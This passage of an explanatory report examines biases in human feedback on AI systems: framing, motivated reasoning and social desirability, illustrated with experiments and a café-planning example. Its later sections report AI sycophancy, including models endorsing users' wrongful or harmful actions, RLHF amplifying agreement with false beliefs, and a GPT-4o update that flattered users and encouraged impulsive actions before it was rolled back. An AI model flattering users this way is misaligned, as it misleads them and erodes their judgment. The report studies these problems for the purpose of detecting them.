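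Rachev and colleagues note that some researchers don't consider these choices mistaken, arguing that the two frames lead people to different inferences about what the text leaves out. The description of program A doesn't mention the other 400 people, for instance, so a reader might take it to mean that *at least* 200 will survive. On that reading, program A is better than program C. An analyst who wants a strict test should state both halves of the outcome somewhere, or ask people afterwards what they understood.

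Such an experiment is useful for combining signals because randomly assigning the wording gives the two groups the same preferences on average. Subtracting one group's average response from the other's therefore removes the preference and leaves the effect of the wording. Unlike Martin's subtraction of one signal from another, this comparison can detect a bias that affects every signal equally. Repeating it for choices, stated preferences, ratings and emotional reactions shows how strongly the frame affects each one. In the statistical model of shared distortion, these effects provide estimates of the relative sizes of the loadings.

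The comparison does not show which frame gives the right answer. To determine that, the analyst needs a *reference condition*, which is a set of circumstances for choosing or judging that they treat as undistorted. Selecting one requires a normative assumption. Without one, the choices under both frames can still set bounds on the preference.

### Ratings and bodily reactions

The disease problem measures hypothetical choices, but frames also affect ratings. *Computational meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases* recounts a 1988 study by Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth in which people rated ground beef as better tasting and less greasy when the label said 75% lean than when it said 25% fat. The label had less effect when people also tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth explained this with an averaging model, in which the taste is a second piece of evidence that reduces the weight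 of the label. If they are right, frames should matter most when people judge something they haven't experienced, such as a café that hasn't opened.

Framing effects tend to be small when the frame changes the description of a single attribute. *Cultural Variability in the Attribute Framing Effect* cites an estimate of 0.26 standard deviations. An analyst needs about 230 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual significance threshold, compared with about 33 for an effect of 0.69. A test on a few dozen annotators that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

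Ring (2015), in *The framing effect and skin conductance responses*, tested whether framing affects a bodily reaction. Forty psychology students wore electrodes that could deliver an unpleasant but not painful shock. Before each of 24 trials, a screen gave the probability either that they would receive a shock or that they would not, so a 20% chance of a shock might appear as an 80% chance of no shock. Ring measured their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, during the seven seconds before they found out. Skin conductance was higher when the screen gave the probability of receiving a shock, although the odds were the same and the students had completed a questionnaire testing whether they could convert one statement into the other. The actual probability of a shock also affected their arousal.

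The students had nothing to choose or rate, and arousal indicates how strongly a person reacts, not whether they like something. Ring also could not determine whether the emotional reaction causes the difference in judgment or results from it. These three experiments show that frames can affect a choice, a rating and a bodily reaction, but each used different people and a different frame, so they don't show whether one frame can affect several signals from the same person.

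### The same wine at three prices

Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, came closer to answering this by recording ratings and brain activity from the same people. They recruited 54 people and excluded 24, mostly for moving their heads in the brain scanner. The remaining 30 tasted three wines through a tube, in 108 sips totalling less than a glass. All three wines cost €12 a bottle in shops, but participants saw a price of €3, €6 or €18 on a screen before each sip, and every wine appeared at every price. After swallowing, they rated the wine's pleasantness on a nine-point scale.

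Identical wines received an average rating of 4.19 when labelled €3 and 5.21 when labelled €18. In half of the trials, participants had to pay a tenth of the displayed price from €45 they had earned in an earlier task. Paying had no detectable effect on the ratings and did not reduce the effect of the price label. Real payments therefore don't necessarily remove a distortion, although these were small (€1.80 at most). Participants also could not refuse a wine, so the payments do not show whether the labels would have changed what people bought.

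A week later, the same people tasted the wines blind, with no price shown, and gave them an average rating of 5.03. With the blind tasting as a reference, the €3 label lowered the rating by 0.83 points and the €18 label raised it by 0.18, so the low price accounted for more than four-fifths of the gap between the two labels. An analyst who had compared only the two labels could not have known this, and might have assumed that the high price had made the wine seem better than it was.

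This division is less certain than the gap itself. The estimate for the €18 label has a standard error of 0.30, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8. In the blind tasting, participants also drank larger samples, answered a different question (how much they liked the wine), and did not have to taste dozens of sips in a row. During the scans, ratings fell as the session went on. If scanning conditions lowered all ratings by 0.3, the correct baseline would be 4.73, and the low and high labels would account for 0.54 and 0.48 points, or roughly half of the gap each.

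The brain scans suggest that the price labels changed the experience of drinking as well as the ratings. The ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions that respond to rewards, were more active when the displayed price was high. This activity statistically accounted for part of the price's effect on the ratings. The results were significant in tests restricted to regions that Schmidt and colleagues had chosen in advance, but not after a stricter correction for searching the whole brain. If the results are right, an analyst who used brain activity to check the ratings would have found a difference between identical wines in both signals.

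A price label is a looser case of framing than "lean" and "fat" because a price can carry information. Expensive wine may be better on average, so people can reasonably expect more from an €18 bottle, whereas someone who knows that beef is 75% lean learns nothing from "25% fat". The labels in this experiment were false, but whether to use the blind or the labeled rating as the reference condition still depends on the decision that the estimate will inform. If people really enjoy a wine more when they believe it is expensive, the labeled rating may better predict how much they will enjoy it at a restaurant, where they see the price. The blind rating is a better guide to the wine's taste.

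Other informative labels have similar effects. In *Affective Beliefs Influence the Experience of Eating Meat*, pedestrians liked a sample of roast beef less after reading that it came from a factory farm than after reading about a humane farm or a control description. *From attributes to value* found that color-coded food labels mainly discouraged unhealthy choices, much as the low price had the largest effect on the wine ratings. However, some studies have found that food labels mainly encourage healthy choices, so analysts should not assume that negative labels always have the larger effect. This is another reason to include a condition with no label.

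### Wording and display in human feedback on AI

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that how developers ask for human feedback can change the answers. They taught people a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. People then compared pairs of short paths. One path might collect more points immediately, while the other contained better decisions and left the vehicle in a better position to reach the goal. All participants had learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers knew what the participants were trying to achieve.

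Nine people answered each of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the path with more points, compared with the neutral question. The question about decision-making produced an even smaller shift in the intended direction, which was not significant. Other interventions had clearer effects. When the screen displayed each path's points, or how far it fell short of the best possible play, people's preferences moved towards the displayed statistic, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to apply one of the two criteria also moved their preferences towards it.

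Wording can have unintended effects too. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked another group which path they would prefer "to start with". They hoped people would consider the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the answers shifted significantly towards reflecting the quality of the decisions.

These questions are not equivalent, since "better immediate outcomes" means something different from "prefer". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also regard the shifts as useful, because they bring people's answers closer to what the learning algorithm assumes. The danger is that a developer may not know which criterion the question encouraged people to use. If annotators compare Maria's two answers under the question "Which response is more supportive?", the reward model will learn to score supportiveness, even if its developer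 intends it to measure overall quality.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, came closer to the strict definition by looking for equivalent items in an existing dataset, in which 100 annotators had rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

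These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. In another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators sometimes gave very different scores to identical text, so some of the differences between reworded requests must be noise. A framing effect tends to shift ratings in the same direction across people. To isolate it, an analyst needs to know how much ratings change when the wording stays the same, which a consistency check with repeated items would show.

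The way an AI system is described can affect how people rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned 162 people to one of six language models and showed them a page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one. Before using the model, people who had seen an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen a modest one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the work people produced with the model depended on its actual capability, and the description had no detectable effect on that quality.

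The description may also have affected behavior. In the most open-ended task, inventing funny acronyms, people with an inflated description sent more messages, which a platform might interpret as engagement. But the design gave these people weaker models on average, so they may have needed more attempts to get something usable. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding a model's identity when people evaluate it, or at least measuring what they expect. Hiding it would work like the blind wine tasting, as long as people can't recognize the model from its style.

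A label can also change one judgment more than another. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement at four positions in an AI system's answer, with or without a "Sponsored" label, and asked annotators to compare the versions. Annotators preferred the unlabelled advertisement late in the answer rather than after the end, but adding the label reversed this preference. When they were asked which advertisement they would be more likely to click if they had to click one, however, the position after the end came first with or without the label. The click question alone would not have revealed that the label changed which version people liked best. Like a price, the label is informative, and people may have good reasons to want something they know to be advertising kept clearly separate from an answer.

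### What to vary and how to read the results

An analyst can test for framing by creating two or more versions of the same item, assigning them at random and recording every signal under each version. Answer B, which warned Maria that her café would probably close, offers several things to vary:

- *Wording.* One version says that 70% of cafés like hers close within a year, and the other says that 30% stay open.
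- *Order.* Answer B appears above answer A for half of the users and below it for the rest.
- *Labels.* The screen names the model that wrote the answer, describes it as advanced or basic, or gives no information about it.
- *Comparison set.* Users see B alone, next to the flattering answer A, or next to a third answer that is even harsher.

Order also affects AI judges. Ai and colleagues tested eight language models, and even the most consistent gave incompatible verdicts in about a quarter of cases when the two versions swapped places. The comparison set matters partly because choosing and rating are different tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people chose one option over another but rated the rejected option higher. If annotators see suggested answers, the display is worth testing separately. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides a template, comparing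 annotators who work unaided with others who see an AI model's suggestions in various formats, such as text or labels already highlighted on the screen.

Suppose an analyst tests the two wordings of answer B on 500 people who are planning a café, 250 per wording. The following table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers. Each entry shows how much a signal's support for B increases, in standard deviations, when the warning mentions cafés that stay open instead of cafés that close.

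| Signal | Frame affects all signals | Frame affects ratings only |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Stated preference | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Rating | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Emotional reaction | 0.28 | 0.05 |

With 250 people per wording, each entry has a standard error of about 0.09, so differences larger than about 0.18 are unlikely to be due to chance. In the middle column, all four signals move together, so close agreement among them under either wording would not be evidence that the wording had no effect. In the right-hand column, only the ratings are distorted, so comparing them with the other signals can reveal the distortion. The analyst could then change the rating question or give ratings less weight.

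The analyst also has to prevent one signal from influencing another. If Maria rates an answer right after choosing it, she may give it a high score to be consistent, and a frame that affected only her choice would appear to affect both signals. Collecting each signal from a separate random group avoids this, but it reveals only averages. To see whether the same people change on every signal, the analyst has to show each person both versions, far enough apart that they don't notice the repetition. *Extending decision making competence to special populations* did this with two sessions, randomly assigning one version to each.

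If no signal changes, the analyst can conclude only that switching between these two versions makes little difference, and only if the sample was large enough. A distortion common to both versions cancels out of the comparison. For example, if both wordings of the warning begin by praising Maria's flair, the experiment won't show how much the praise affects her.

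## Checking for motivated reasoning

To detect motivated reasoning, an analyst has to change what people want to be true, or compare people who want different things. Rewording answer B cannot show how much Maria's hope of opening a café affects her judgment, because she has the same hope whichever wording she reads.

### How a wish affects reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gave an influential account of how wishes affect beliefs. A person with an *accuracy goal* wants the right answer, while a person with a *directional goal* wants to reach a particular conclusion. People with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But their wish affects which memories they retrieve, which rules of reasoning they apply and how strictly they test the evidence. They don't notice this influence,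 so the conclusion seems objective to them.

In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. People who thought introversion was desirable were quicker to recall times they had behaved like introverts and slower to recall times they had been outgoing. The effect had limits, though. In a similar experiment, extraverts still described themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had come to see as desirable.

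Kunda's experiments on caffeine show how people test unwelcome evidence. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. In a later experiment, readers whose habits put them at risk listed fewer strengths in a study's methods and rated those methods as less sound. They still rated the strong parts of the study above the weak parts, so they were reading carefully despite their bias.

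Results like these don't always show motivated reasoning. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies of whether it deters crime, and each side found more fault with the study that contradicted its view. But someone with good reasons for a belief can reasonably doubt a study that contradicts it. The first caffeine experiment is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning because the men presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine as the women but had nothing to fear from the article.

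Motivated reasoning is a problem for triangulation because it changes a person's beliefs before they produce any signal. If Maria searches answer B for mistakes and accepts answer A without checking, she will come to believe that A is the better assessment. She then has what seems like a good reason to continue from A, rate it highly and recommend that kind of answer to a researcher. Choosing A may also strengthen her belief. In research on cognitive dissonance, people who freely agreed to argue for a position they opposed became less opposed to it, while people who had little choice did not.

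Asking people to be accurate only partly protects against motivated reasoning. Kunda cites experiments in which people were less biased when they expected to justify their judgments to others, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. Other biases persisted despite incentives to be accurate.

### Opposite sides of the same lawsuit

A bargaining experiment shows motivated reasoning affecting both beliefs and behavior. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked 98 business students to negotiate in pairs over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. They randomly made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that the other side had them too. Each student then predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the file, and earned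 a reward for coming close.

Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The students' results counted toward their course grades.

In the control group, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, on average, and 65% of pairs settled (17 of 26). In the other group, students first listed the weaknesses of their own case. Their gap was $4,676, and 96% of pairs settled (22 of 23). The samples were small, and the instruction to look for weaknesses may have hinted at what the researchers wanted. Even so, the control group's gap is hard to explain as a difference in knowledge or taste, since the students had identical files and were assigned roles at random. It also seems to be more than a bargaining tactic, because the students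 had a reason to predict accurately.

Warning people about the bias did not have the same benefit. In earlier research by Babcock and colleagues, students who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but apparently thought themselves immune. They settled no more often than students who had not learned about it. A developer who only warns annotators about flattery should not expect much improvement.

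*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier experiment with the same lawsuit that tested when the bias arises. Some students learned their role before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. If people's wishes change how they read evidence, the students who learned their role after reading should be less biased. Pairs who knew their roles from the start did settle less often than the others.

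The size of that effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They judged the replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis assigned most of the credibility to there being no effect. They also found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect of knowing one's role on settlement. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also traced the bias to selective evaluation of information.

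Wishes can also distort beliefs about other people. In *Conveniently Upset*, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) studied a game in which one player could take tokens from another. The other player could accept a side payment that reduced the total available to both. Players who were able to take more took more, and were also more likely to believe that the other player had accepted a side payment. The difference in beliefs remained even when players were offered a prize for accuracy. An analyst who saw only the players' choices and stated beliefs might conclude that they were punishing corruption, when the belief was partly an excuse for taking tokens.

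### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

A sycophantic assistant gives a motivated reasoner the favorable case they would otherwise have to construct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied the consequences in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. They endorsed the writer's behavior in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of the actions in a collection of harmful ones, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

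Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict taken from the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants were told it came from a person or an AI system. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a critical model over eight rounds of live chat. The following table shows how much higher or lower each measure was after sycophantic replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

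| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
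| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All the signals a developer would normally collect favor the sycophantic replies. Those signals would not capture that users become less willing to apologize or make amends, which a friend or partner would notice.

The measures of repair and future use cover only intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologized or came back. The closest evidence about behavior is an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In those letters, 75% of people who received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones.

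The experiments also had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval. As with the wine labels, the difference between two opposite treatments doesn't show how much each contributes. Criticism may have made people more willing to apologize than they would have been without advice, and flattery may have made them less willing.

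In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Participants then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary model, or after chatting with a model instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of 249 experts had predicted that it would push them apart. The more sycophantic model weakened this convergence, but did not drive people further apart than having no chat.

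Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn from the information in the advice and discount its usual bias, so only unexpected flattery misleads them. Participants also rated the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The two studies are compatible, since a flattering adviser can be worse than a critical one and still be better than none. The subject may also matter, because someone describing a quarrel has more pride at stake than someone choosing investments. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions.

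None of this proves that motivated reasoning caused the higher ratings. People might simply learn from a reply that they were right, as they would from any adviser. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports more specific evidence from three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants regarded chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased, as Kunda's account predicts. Prior beliefs could also explain part of this pattern, since people who think a view is correct tend to see its opponents as biased.

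In the same experiments, validation made the conversations enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Whether a preference for flattery is a mistake depends partly on whether people enjoy the flattery or believe it. If Maria knows that answer A is flattery and enjoys it anyway, her high rating partly expresses a taste, but if she rates A highly because she thinks it assesses the café accurately, the rating rests on a false belief. An analyst can distinguish these cases by asking her to rate pleasantness and accuracy separately, though her enjoyment may still affect the accuracy rating.

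### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

In RLHF, a slight bias in annotators' judgments can become a strong bias in a model's behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief, such as Maria's belief that her café will make money, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

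In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(t × r) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the response's reward and t is the training pressure, which is higher when the penalty for straying from the original model is weaker. The odds that the trained model agrees with the user are therefore

odds after training = odds before training × M(agree) / M(correct)

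where M(agree) is the average of e^(t × r) over the original model's agreeing responses, and M(correct) is the same average over its correcting responses. Sycophancy increases exactly when M(agree) is larger. Under weak training pressure, this happens when agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

That difference in reward comes from the annotators. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, let P be the probability that an annotator prefers the agreeing one. The *bias statistic* B is the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the standard RLHF formula describes annotators correctly, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when B is positive. Under that formula, ln(P / (1 − P)) equals the agreeing response's reward minus the correcting response's, so B is the average difference in reward.

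Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time in every such pair. B is then about 0.2, and so is the difference in reward. If the original model agrees with Maria 30% of the time, the trained model will agree 54% of the time when t is 5, 76% when t is 10 and 96% when t is 20, even though the annotators prefer agreement only slightly.

B can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose one in ten agreeing responses is so reckless that annotators reject it 99% of the time, and that they prefer the rest 55% of the time, as before. The strong rejections outweigh the mild preferences, so B is about −0.3 and very weak training slightly reduces sycophancy. But with a t of 10, the model agrees 74% of the time, because training has eliminated the reckless responses and made the mildly flattering ones more common. A developer who checked only average rewards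 would have wrongly predicted that sycophancy would fall.

The proof also needs a margin for error when the formula doesn't fit annotators exactly. For instance, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.2 guarantees a higher average reward for agreement only if the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by less than about 2 percentage points on average. And training cannot amplify a response that the original model never gives, so a model that is confident of the facts is less vulnerable.

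To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer or a challenge to the model's correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Correcting responses therefore scored higher on most prompts, at least on questions with clear factual answers.

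Balancing the opinions in the training data would not solve the problem, because B measures a preference for agreeing with whichever user is asking. B can be positive for prompts on both sides of an issue, and the reward model then learns that agreement is good in general. Annotators may reward agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as Maria does, but they have not tested this. They also propose subtracting a penalty for agreement with false beliefs, just large enough to stop training from increasing that agreement. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is difficult when a response endorses a belief through emphasis alone.

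### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how several favorable signals led the company to release a sycophantic model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

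The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence about the new version:

- *Offline evaluations*, which test a model on prepared tasks, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
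- *A/B tests*, which give the new version to a small share of users, suggested that people liked it. These tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- *Expert testers*, who spend time talking with each new model, gave a mixed verdict. Some said that it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". The several measures in the A/B tests were far from independent of one another or of the training. If people click thumbs-up on responses that validate them, training on those clicks produces more validation, and a test that counts the same clicks will show an improvement. People may also prefer the new responses, and use the model more often, for the same reason. The offline evaluations did not share this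 bias, but they measured other things and so couldn't expose it.

The testers compared the model's behavior with OpenAI's written guidelines and, unlike users, were not asking about their own doubts or quarrels. By the reasoning of Bovens and Hartmann's model, their unease deserved more weight than another favorable user metric, because users would probably have liked a flattering model whether or not it served them well. But the warning was harder to recognize at the time than it seems in hindsight. The testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine. Without that rate, nobody can calculate how strong a warning their reaction was.

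After restoring the old version, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. Other planned changes included an optional early testing phase for users and better offline and A/B tests.

### Sycophancy in current models

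The most recent broad comparison suggests that sycophancy is still normal but isn't increasing. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Conlon and Schwardmann report sending 60 standard opening messages, one for each possible leaning on their 30 decisions, to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in the main experiment, which gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They were much less sycophantic than the version instructed to flatter, and there was no upward trend among newer models.

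This comparison covers only first replies to questions about economic decisions, so it could miss models that give in after repeated pressure or that flatter people mainly about personal matters. The endorsement rates from Cheng and colleagues cover personal matters, but for an older generation of models. To learn how a particular model behaves, a developer should test it on the kinds of conversations its users have.

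### Third-party judgments and reversed positions

An analyst can combine these experiments' methods to check whether people's wishes affect a set of signals. Suppose 600 people read the financial details of a café like Maria's. The analyst randomly assigns a third of them to imagine that they want to open it, a third to imagine being a business partner who wants to withdraw, and a third to read as outsiders. Everyone then rates how accurately answers A and B assess the café's chances. The following table shows invented results on a ten-point scale.

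| Reader | Answer A (praise) | Answer B (warning) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to open the café | 7.4 | 6.0 | +1.4 |
| Wants to withdraw | 5.2 | 7.4 | −2.2 |
| Outsider | 5.8 | 7.0 | −1.2 |

The question has the same correct answer for everyone, so the 3.6-point gap between the two interested groups comes from their wishes. Compared with the outsiders' result, wanting to open the café shifts the comparison 2.6 points towards A, and wanting to withdraw shifts it 1.0 point towards B. As with framing, repeating the experiment with the other signals would show whether the wish affects them too. The question for each signal must be one on which all the groups should agree. If the analyst asked which answer was more useful, the partner might have good reasons to disagree with the owner. Imagined wishes are also probably weaker than real ones, so a small gap would not show that Maria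 is unbiased.

Outsiders are useful mainly for judging facts and shared standards. They can estimate whether the café will survive, but not how much having tried would matter to Maria. They can also all make the same mistake. The forum verdicts that Cheng and colleagues used reflect the norms of one online community, although judgments from other paid participants led to similar conclusions. Annotators who share a user's misconception would likewise be a poor reference.

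Reversing the user's position also tests the assistant. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, then whether they are getting shorter, and probably gets an affirming reply both times. A developer could present Maria's figures once as a plan she loves and once as a plan she wants to abandon. If the assistant's estimate of the café's chances changes with her wishes, she can't learn anything about those chances from its encouragement. A developer can test a reward model the same way, by checking whether it scores an identical assessment higher when the user already agrees with it.

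Asking users directly whether an assistant is sycophantic gives mixed results. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with two chatbots, most participants did not notice that one was much more sycophantic, and they rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability. But when *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people specific questions about uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement, they rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on these traits than less sycophantic ones. People also seem to differ in what they want from an assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people chose among three assistants, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Adding a question about uncritical agreement therefore takes little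 effort and can help detect sycophancy, but a low score does not rule out flattery that people failed to notice.

The bargaining experiments also suggest asking for a judgment before people know which conclusion will favor them. An analyst could ask Maria what share of revenue a café can safely spend on rent, then show her the figure for her own café, and compare her first answer with the limit she defends afterwards.

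## Checking for social desirability

Suppose Maria reads the two answers about her café while her future business partner looks over her shoulder. She continues the conversation from B, the critical answer, gives it a 9, nods as she reads it, and says she wants an assistant that tells her the truth. When she is alone that evening, she goes back to answer A. B still serves her better, but an analyst who saw only the first session would overestimate how much she wants criticism.

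Two processes can make people look better than they are. In *impression management*, a person adjusts what they say or do for an audience, and usually knows it. In *self-deceptive enhancement*, a person sincerely believes something flattering but untrue about themselves, similar to the self-serving beliefs in motivated reasoning. If Maria hates criticism but tells her partner she welcomes it, she might know this is false, or she might really believe it.

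Anonymity reduces impression management because it removes the audience. It does much less to reduce self-deceptive enhancement, since people can't report a truth they don't recognize, and they still want to protect their opinion of themselves. If people give the same answers anonymously as they do under their names, those answers may still be too favorable.

### Sensitive questions in surveys

Researchers can measure misreporting directly when they have records to compare with people's answers. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) give two examples. In the earliest US National Election Studies, respondents overreported voting by 10 to 15 percentage points. A meta-analysis by Tourangeau and Yan found that 30–70% of people whose drug use had been clinically confirmed underreported it.

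Tourangeau and Yan (2007) concluded in *Sensitive questions in surveys* that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and largely situational, depending on whether the person has anything embarrassing to report and on how the survey is designed. That pattern fits impression management better than self-deception, because a person's sincere but flattering self-image should persist from one survey to the next. The range of 30–70% is too wide for an analyst to borrow a standard correction from earlier studies.

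Preferences are harder to check, because no record exists of how much Maria really wants candor. An analyst has to vary the audience, or what people can hide from it, and see whether the signals change.

### Voting and giving

Actions can change with the audience too. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested this on 180,002 households before Michigan's August 2006 primary, in an experiment described in J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Eleven days before the election, they sent about 80,000 of the households one of four letters, all urging people to do their civic duty and vote. They then checked public records to see who had voted. Turnout was 29.7% among households that received no letter.

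| What the letter contained | Increase in turnout (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Appeal to civic duty only | 1.8 |
| Appeal, and notice that researchers were studying the household's voting | 2.5 |
| Appeal, and the household's own voting records | 4.9 |
| Appeal, and the neighbors' voting records | 8.1 |

The last two letters also said that people would find out afterwards who had voted. The letter about neighbors raised turnout by 6.3 percentage points more than the appeal to civic duty did. Exposure to the neighbors' judgment probably explains much of this difference, but the letter also told people how often their neighbors voted, which could have raised turnout for other reasons.

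The wish to look like a good citizen can lead people both to vote and to say that they voted. It can therefore bias voting records as well as survey answers, even though voting might seem more trustworthy because it takes time and leaves a record. If this wish brings more nonvoters to the polls, survey answers and voting records will agree better, even if nobody cares more about who wins. The effect can also continue after people are no longer being watched. People who received the letter about their neighbors were still more likely to vote in three later elections, the last one two years afterwards, though not in the presidential election of November 2008.

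Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied generosity when people can avoid knowing whom they hurt. In the basic version of their experiment, one player chose between two payments:

- Option A gave the chooser $6 and the other player $1.
- Option B gave each player $5.

Here 74% chose B. In another version, the choosers still saw their own payments, but a coin toss had determined whether A or B was better for the other player. They could find out which by clicking a button, for free. When the two players' interests conflicted, only 37% chose the generous option, and about half the participants never clicked. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others".

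In a comment on this experiment, Larson and Capra (2009) tested whether people avoided the button simply because clicking took effort, delayed their payment or felt worse than doing nothing. They replaced the button with two folders, so that learning the other player's payment took the same effort and time as remaining ignorant. They also arranged the payments so that not even the researchers could tell who had chosen what. When the consequences were visible, 78% of people chose the generous option, compared with 22% when people could avoid seeing them.

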